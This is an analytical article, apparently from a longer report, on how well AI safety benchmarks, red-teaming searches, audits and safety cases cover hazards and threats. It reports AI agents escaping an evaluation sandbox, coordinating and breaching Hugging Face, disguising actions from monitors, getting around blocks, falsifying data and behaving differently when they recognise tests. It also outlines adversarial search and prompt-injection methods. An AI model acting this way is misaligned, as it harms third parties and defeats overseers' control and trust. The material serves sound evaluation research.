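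AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per hazard do much better, but even with no violations they could not show that a system fails on fewer than 0.1 per cent of prompts in a given category, which would take nearly 3,000 prompts. A system with one violation in 1,000 would meet the threshold for Excellent in that hazard, but the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.5 per cent.

Adding cells weakens the evidence for each cell unless the tester also adds prompts. If a tester spreads 1,000 prompts evenly over 100 cells and none produces a failure, the average failure rate across the cells is unlikely to exceed 0.3 per cent. But each cell has only ten prompts, so the corresponding limit for any one cell is 26 per cent. A single cell with that failure rate would raise the average by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

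The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. A supplier could turn 100 original requests into 1,000 prompts by writing each in ten styles. If the versions of a request tend to pass or fail together, the test provides closer to 100 prompts' worth of evidence, and the limit is nearer 3 per cent than 0.3 per cent. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues include this kind of padding in a questionnaire about how benchmarks can mislead, which was an early version of BenchRisk, a method for rating benchmarks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) traces BenchRisk to problems that could have given users of an earlier MLCommons benchmark a false sense of safety.

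The upper limit rises further if the judge misses violations. If it misses a fifth of them, finding no violations in 100 prompts gives an upper limit of 3.0/0.8, or about 3.7 per cent.

### The population behind the sample

AILuminate nearly meets the requirement for random drawing, but only for its own pool of prompts. MLCommons drew the official set at random, so a clean result would support an upper limit on how often the model fails on prompts like the suppliers'. The suppliers did not draw their prompts at random from what people ask chatbots. MLCommons recorded in the questionnaire that it had adopted none of three proposed ways to make the prompts more like real use, including collecting them from deployed systems. Privacy makes such collection difficult, and real conversations would contain few requests in the rarer categories.

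Red-team prompts are even further from a random sample, because a red-teamer writes each prompt in response to the model's last answer. The number of failures found then depends on the person's skill and when they stop, as well as on the model. Fifty failed attempts by an expert may be more reassuring than 500 by a beginner, but the formula counts every attempt equally, so the 500 would count as stronger evidence.

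An attacker also needs only one success. A model that fails on 3 per cent of prompts in a category could still pass a test of 100 prompts. Someone who then draws 50 prompts at random from that category has a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better, because their later prompts are not random.

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues report a preliminary example from PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI systems. Its program improved prompts by trial and error, and their success rate rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. A test with a fixed list of prompts would have measured a rate of about 8 per cent. The AILuminate team acknowledges that an expert attacking a particular model with adaptive methods would get a "substantially higher unsafe rate".

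FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, compared random and guided attacks in 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its press release, describes 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts, all tried on each of four models. It counted attacks that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cybersecurity:

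| Model | Successes in 1,000 random attacks | Successes in 500 guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Gemini, 1.8 per cent of random attacks succeeded, compared with 46 per cent of guided ones, so a limit calculated from the random attacks could not have been used to estimate what an expert could do. For the two models with no successes, the random attacks support an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the success rate, but only for random combinations from the same list. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor. The zeros do not mean that these models refused everything, because an attack that worked on half the requests in an area would not have counted as a success.

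### Rainbow Teaming's archive

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) turned the grid into a way of searching for failures. The method builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution found so far for each cell of a grid. Here the solutions are adversarial prompts, and the grid's two dimensions are usually risk category and attack style. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) sets out the method, which repeats these steps:

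1. The program picks a prompt from the archive and, separately, a target cell.
2. A language model, called the mutation operator, rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell's risk category and attack style.
3. The model under test answers the new prompt.
4. A preference model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. If the new answer is more harmful, the new prompt takes the cell.

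Suppose the archive holds a prompt about fraud and the target cell is for harassment in another style. The rewritten prompt competes only with the current prompt in that cell, not with a very effective prompt about fraud. The search therefore can't end up with a hundred versions of its single best attack, as an ordinary search for the most harmful answer easily could.

Taking starting points from other cells also speeds up the search, because an attack that works for one hazard may work for another after small changes. But it also means that the number of filled cells is not a count of distinct faults. If one attack spreads to 20 cells with only its subject changed, all 20 failures may come from one weakness in the model's safety training.

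The grid keeps the prompts varied in subject and style, and the method also checks their wording. It discards a new prompt that is too similar to the one it came from, as measured by BLEU, the text-overlap measure that Ren and colleagues applied to translations. BLEU compares words and phrases, so two prompts that use the same idea in different words can both pass.

On every model tested, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, more than 90 per cent of the attacks in the archive succeeded. Training a model on prompts from the archive made it more resistant to further attacks. The success rate is evidence that the search works, but it doesn't measure how often a typical attempt succeeds, because the archive keeps only the best attempt in each cell. Suppose a program tries 2,000 prompts to fill 100 cells, and 92 of the 100 prompts it keeps succeed. The archive's success rate is 92 per cent,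 even if most of the 2,000 attempts failed.

The best prompt found so far for a cell may still be unsuccessful, because the preference model only decides which of two answers is worse, and both could be refusals. A tester must separately check that the answer is harmful before counting it as a failure. If the answers in 92 of 100 occupied cells are harmful, the model has known failures in 92 per cent of the grid. In the other eight cells, the model might be robust, the search might have stopped too soon, or the combination of risk and style might make no sense, much as some branches of a program can never run.

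*Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges that its categories are fixed in advance, so the search can't add a row for a hazard its designers overlooked. The size of the grid also limits how many prompts the archive can hold, and the search takes a lot of computation. *RainbowPlus*, a 2025 successor, relaxed the limit on prompts by keeping several in each cell and scoring them individually instead of in pairs. This helps a tester see whether a cell contains one weakness or several, but someone still has to choose the rows and columns.

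FAR.AI's search combines attack styles, whereas Rainbow Teaming gives each prompt only one. The list has more than 60 techniques. Sixty techniques make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three, so 1,500 attacks can try only a small part of the combinations. HELM avoided a similar problem by covering tasks and domains separately, which risks missing failures that occur only when a particular task and domain are combined.

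### Adding attack styles to hazards

MLCommons has also added attacks to AILuminate. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, a draft, keeps the 12 hazards and compares a system's answers to ordinary hazardous prompts with its answers to the same kinds of prompt under attack. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results for 39 unnamed systems. Under attack, 35 of them dropped in grade, 29 by one grade and six by two. Three were graded Very Good on ordinary prompts, but none was graded higher than Good under attack.

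The other four kept their grades, which seems to conflict with a statement on MLCommons' overview page that no system's jailbreak score matched its safety rating. Both could be true if those four systems did slightly worse, but not enough to lower their grades.

The published boundaries between grades are 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 per cent violating answers, which implies a reference score of about 15.4 per cent. A system could therefore give violating answers to more than a fifth of the prompts and still be graded Good, though the judges' false alarms probably inflate these figures.

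These results are good evidence that tests that cover only hazards miss failures. They are weaker evidence for broad grids, because the added prompts were designed to be harder as well as different. A single effective attack style might have lowered most of the grades by itself. To measure the benefit of breadth, testers could run the same number of prompts in one style and in ten, then count the distinct failures found with each set. The test would need several models, because PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. That variation is also a reason to expect some benefit from trying many styles.

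Testers also lack an agreed list of attack styles. MLCommons (2026) complained that organisations were testing different, often unstated, sets of attacks, which made their coverage claims hard to justify to auditors. It proposed a taxonomy based on how an attack influences the model, with rules that assign every attack to exactly one category. Such rules would let two testers count the same suite in the same way. They fit less well with searches like FAR.AI's, because one attack can combine several techniques and a single category would record only part of it.

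### Different lists of hazards

Lists of hazards also differ, even between versions of the same benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) describes AILuminate's predecessor, which named 13 hazard categories and had tests for seven of them, or 54 per cent. AILuminate 1.0 tests all 12 of its categories. Much of that gain came from new tests, but MLCommons had also changed the list.

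AILuminate leaves out bias, which HELM measures, because MLCommons considers it a hazard that appears over many interactions and cannot be judged from single answers. OpenAI's August update on its GPT-5.6 models reports separate results for gore and for material unsuitable for users under 18, neither of which is among AILuminate's 12 hazards. The lists differ partly because products and policies differ. A company whose chatbot has teenage users needs a category that would make little sense for an internal office tool.

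Taxonomies also differ in how finely they divide hazards. AILuminate has 12 hazards, while SORRY-Bench, which supplied test data for RACC, has 44 categories of harmful request. A suite with one prompt for each AILuminate hazard would cover 100 per cent of that taxonomy, but at most 27 per cent of SORRY-Bench's categories if each prompt belonged to only one of them. Neither figure is more correct, so a claim of hazard coverage means little without the name of the taxonomy and the number of prompts per category.

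Even the prompts in one taxonomy may not fall naturally into its categories. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues used an algorithm to group AILuminate's prompts by meaning into 13 clusters, which GPT-4 labelled. Two labels, violent crimes and intellectual property, appeared twice, so the clusters had only 11 different labels for 12 hazards. This suggests that some categories contain distinct groups of prompts that a single score would merge. It isn't a serious objection to the taxonomy, which MLCommons designed around kinds of harm, not similar wording.

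A benchmark can also miss important requests within a category it covers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI and a US government centre. According to Scale, existing benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas these questions could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Many of those answers may have been appropriate, since chemists need such information. A benchmark of openly harmful requests would not show how a model handles such questions, even though its table would list chemical weapons as covered.

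### Petri: coverage by seeds and scores

AILuminate and Rainbow Teaming mostly concern single answers to harmful requests. Some failures need a longer interaction, such as a model deceiving its user during a task. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that uses language models to look for such behaviour. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a situation to investigate. An auditor model turns the seed into a plan and converses with the model under test, often simulating the tools and the setting. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

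Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds, for 1,554 combinations of seed and model. The audits found examples of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. The auditor chooses each message in response to the model's last one, so the conversation can go in directions the seed's author did not plan, which is not possible with a fixed prompt. Two runs of the same seed can also differ, so a single run can miss behavior that another would reveal.

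Petri's grid has seeds along one side and scored behaviours along the other. The judge can score every transcript for every behaviour, so one run with 111 seeds and, say, 20 behaviours produces 2,220 scores for each model and leaves no cells empty. But many of those scores are uninformative, because the seed gives the model little chance to show the behaviour. If a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem, for example, the model could flatter the user but could hardly undermine oversight, so a zero for undermining oversight would reveal little. A more useful coverage figure would count only the cells where the model had an opportunity to misbehave.

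The audit can miss a behaviour if no seed creates a situation that brings it out, or if the behaviour appears in a transcript but matches none of the judge's dimensions. Researchers can narrow the audit further by running only some of the seeds. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, gives an example that runs only those tagged "sycophancy". It recommends a companion tool, Petri Bloom, for measuring one behaviour reproducibly instead of exploring many.

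The limit for zero failures does not apply to these audits, because people chose the seeds rather than drawing them at random from the situations a model will meet. Even a random sample would underestimate failures if the model could recognise a test and behave better during it. Petri 2.0 therefore includes changes that make its scenarios more realistic. This realism matters beyond research because Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

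## Frontier developers' reports: coverage of threat models

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with what capabilities. A hazard grid can be less specific, with a row for cyberattacks but no details of who would carry them out or how a model would help. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, use threat models to decide which dangerous capabilities to test. They publish many of the results in system cards, reports on a model's tests and safeguards.

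In a system card, the developer typically lists threats, reports tests for them and explains why the model is safe enough to release. This involves a claim about coverage, even if nobody calculates a percentage, because the conclusion depends on the list including every serious threat and on each test representing its threat.

### An inability argument for cyber risk

A safety case states such claims openly. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers in safety-critical industries keep them up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

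Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketched one for cyber risk. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They make an inability argument, which means arguing that a model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. It has four steps:

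1. The developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks. These could be capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a computer system.
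3. The developer sets a threshold based on how well more skilled attackers, such as cybersecurity apprentices, do on the same tasks.
4. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability and compare the results with the threshold.

Suppose non-experts solve 20 per cent of the exercises using only web search, while apprentices solve 50 per cent. If the model's help raises the non-experts' score to 30 per cent, they have improved but still fall short of the apprentices. The argument would fail if it raised their score to 55 per cent. These baselines are hard to measure, partly because volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers.

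Each step depends on a further claim, for example that the risk models are well chosen or that the exercises predict success in real attacks. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting these claims with experiments and outside reviews. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and that separate scores may not show what the model can do by combining skills.

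To keep the list manageable, they recommend testing at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If a language model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. This is reasonable if attacks can be ranked in a single order of difficulty, but a language model might fail at something a beginner can do and still succeed at something experts find hard.

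The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. These categories cover every attack, but only because the novel one includes everything the developer hasn't thought of. The template relies on monitoring after release to catch novel attacks, and on plans to revise the safety case or take the model offline. Harm could happen before the developer responds, and the developer has a strong commercial reason to keep the model available.

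They also suggest giving each claim a probability. Suppose a developer is 80 per cent sure that the list of risk models is complete, 90 per cent sure that the tasks represent them, 90 per cent sure that testers drew out the model's full ability, and 95 per cent sure that the scores are right. If each figure assumes that the earlier claims hold, the probability that the whole argument works is

$$0.80\times0.90\times0.90\times0.95\approx0.62$$

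Making the scores certain would raise this only to 0.65. Making the list certain to be complete would raise it to 0.77. (The model could still be safe if the argument failed, but the argument would no longer be a reason to think so.)

Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument but does not claim it would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

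### Requirements in the EU code

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, from which Prandi and colleagues took their 22 categories, agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, using information that includes serious incidents and near misses.

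For each risk, the developer writes scenarios for how the harm could come about. It then runs state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and usually brings in independent evaluators. The number and detail of the scenarios must be "appropriate", with no fixed minimum. A regulator can therefore ask why a scenario is missing, but has no complete official list against which to calculate coverage.

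Developers don't need independent evaluators for a risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as one they have already assessed. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and found no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons save work, but they can easily miss a threat that the first assessment missed.

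### An attack from inside an evaluation

In July 2026, a test of cyber capabilities led to a serious incident. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, using software tools over many steps, in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

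According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got around the network controls on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

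OpenAI had considered part of this outcome. It designed the controls to prevent unauthorised internet connections and to track what each model did on the network, so it had allowed for a model getting out. But OpenAI says it did not expect the agents to coordinate, and that it set the controls according to its understanding of the threat at the time. This suggests that it had not planned for hundreds of agents working together to attack another company.

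By the time the evaluation resumed on 7 July, however, OpenAI no longer had to imagine most of the steps:

- In May, agents in training runs left messages for one another in a service that supplied software packages. Some used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the same service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
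- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but agents found another one after the evaluation resumed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the message board at the time. The problem was therefore partly one of communication, because some staff had seen the threat before the people who could have stopped the tests included it in their plans.

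### What the inability argument would have missed

A safety case based on the 2024 template would probably have left out this threat. The template covers attacks by people who use a model, from beginners to well-resourced states. Goemans and colleagues called autonomous attacks by AI systems speculative and left them to later research. They also wrote the template for decisions about releasing a model, whereas the July attack happened during testing and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

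A different weakness of the proxy tasks was that their scores could understate what an agent could do. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent could therefore get no credit on its assigned task while helping to break into a real company's systems.

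OpenAI and METR also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. Under either explanation, testers should check whether models steal answers, but if METR is right, they also need to check whether models tamper with the scoring process.

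OpenAI made many changes after the incident. The main ones correspond to particular gaps:

| Gap | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|
| Agents attacked systems outside their task | A test with tempting targets planted outside the assigned task |
| Agents with separate tasks worked together | Tests of whether agents look for one another and follow instructions left by other agents |
| One shared service gave agents a way out | Stricter isolation with several independent layers |
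| Staff saw warnings but let the tests continue | Round-the-clock alerts, with an expectation that staff pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
| An unreleased model caused most of the harm | Alignment tests that a model must pass before wider internal use |

OpenAI also expanded monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened.

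Programmers do something similar when they turn a reported fault into a regression test. If a customer complains about the price of a parcel weighing exactly 10, the programmers can add `fee(10, False, False)` to the suite. The test will catch the same fault if it returns, but it does little to check the discount for members.

### GPT-6 Astra, from threat model to conclusion

OpenAI could not make an inability argument for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. Based on tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on 6 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reported the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

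By the time Astra was released, OpenAI had decided that it reached this level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The case for releasing Astra therefore rests on its safeguards and its behaviour. To reduce misuse, OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features at first. But Astra might also attack a system without being asked, as the agents did in July. OpenAI's reasoning about this second threat runs roughly as follows:

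| Step | Astra |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The model attacks systems outside its assigned task when the task is very hard |
| Required capability | Finding and exploiting flaws without human guidance, which OpenAI says Astra can do |
| Proxy task | The hardest ExploitGym problems, with a second, easier target planted in the surrounding system |
| Threshold | A run fails if the model attacks the planted target |
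| Result | Astra made no such attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol made substantial ones in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting |
| Conclusion | Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope |

The improvement is large, and OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test. But the conclusion only compares the model with Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, so the model could be much safer than Sol and still be unsafe. OpenAI writes that the result provides limited evidence about other tasks because the test used only two planted services. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of this and other limitations.

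Other tests in the card covered more kinds of behaviour. When a second model had blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was an access error or a warning, the figures were 64 per cent for Sol and 19 per cent for Astra. In a test with an unauthorised message board, Sol followed the harmful instructions on it in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

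For broader evidence, OpenAI used 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept the start of each conversation and had the models write a new final turn, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's rate is about one in 1,600, so a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

This simulation covers ordinary work better than a few specially designed tests can. It is less suited to detecting behaviour that develops over several turns or days, as happened in July, because only the final turn is new. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside users.

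According to the card, OpenAI noticed during internal testing that agents were communicating with other agents belonging to the same user, but none of its measurements captures this. In the staff simulation, OpenAI tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour, up from six. These measurements all cover behaviour, and none shows how many of Astra's neurons or features the tests exercised.

### A different test of the same threat

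AISI tested a similar threat in a different setting and got a different result. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Another model simulated every response, so Astra could not reach any real systems. In some runs, Astra created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to its assignment.

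| Test | Runs in which Astra attacked something outside its task |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's planted targets | None |
| AISI, rules did not mention internet access | 60 of 499, or 12.0% |
| AISI, rules more clearly prohibited internet access | 2 of 500, or 0.4% |

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether a model on a hard cyber task would attack something outside that task. Anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result might have recorded the threat as covered, with no failures found. The difference between the two organisations' results shows that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of proxy task, and the change in AISI's figures shows that even the wording of the rules affects it.

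Ambiguity may explain some of AISI's higher figure, because the first set of rules didn't mention the internet, but it doesn't explain all of it. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to lead to attacks, Astra's reasoning always addressed the scope of the task, and Astra often went ahead anyway.

### Finding threats missing from the list

AISI based its test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face incident for its planted targets and message-board tests. Incident reports can reveal threats that planners left out, but they usually arrive after some harm has occurred. Near misses, such as OpenAI's alerts in May and June, could provide the same information earlier.

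Outside red teams can find failures that a developer's own tests miss. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input). If every attempt had the same independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 3.1 per cent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, also tried prompt injection. On its scenarios, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol. The two sets of attacks were different, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's figure is wrong, but it does show that a model with a very high internal score can fail more often than a reader might expect.

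Open-ended testing can also reveal behaviour nobody anticipated. For example, AISI used a version of Petri for its simulations, and OpenAI plans to use alignment audits to look for failures that its existing tests miss. But AISI acknowledges that its evaluations covered only "a small band of undesired behaviors".

Outside researchers can also work inside a company, with access to its unpublished records. For METR's investigation, three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. After their second draft described gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of records. They eventually examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

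This access provided evidence about how far testers can trust transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors saw. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although they may refer to different records or kinds of manipulation.

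METR's investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the range of dates, and the training incidents in May were out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that no unexplained redactions were important to its conclusions. The researchers also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In proposals described by The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a fuller investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause.

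### When a model recognises a test

A test can cover the right threat and still give a misleading result if the model behaves differently because it detects the test. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent.

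Let $a$ be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, $r_1$ its failure rate in those runs and $r_0$ its failure rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$r=a\,r_1+(1-a)\,r_0$$

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, $r_1$ is zero and the rate of misbehaviour in the other runs is $r/(1-a)$. With $a$ at 50.6 per cent, that is about twice the measured rate $r$.

The correction works only if testers know how often a model recognises a test. They usually estimate this from the chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so these estimates could become less reliable.

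Another approach is to leave out runs in which the model mentions a test. OpenAI did this in the simulation based on staff tasks, where Astra showed signs of recognising the test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. In the remaining runs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that recognition explains the improvement, but this method can't remove runs in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

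Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

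Apollo saw little misbehaviour in its own tests. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing. Because Astra often recognised the tests, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.
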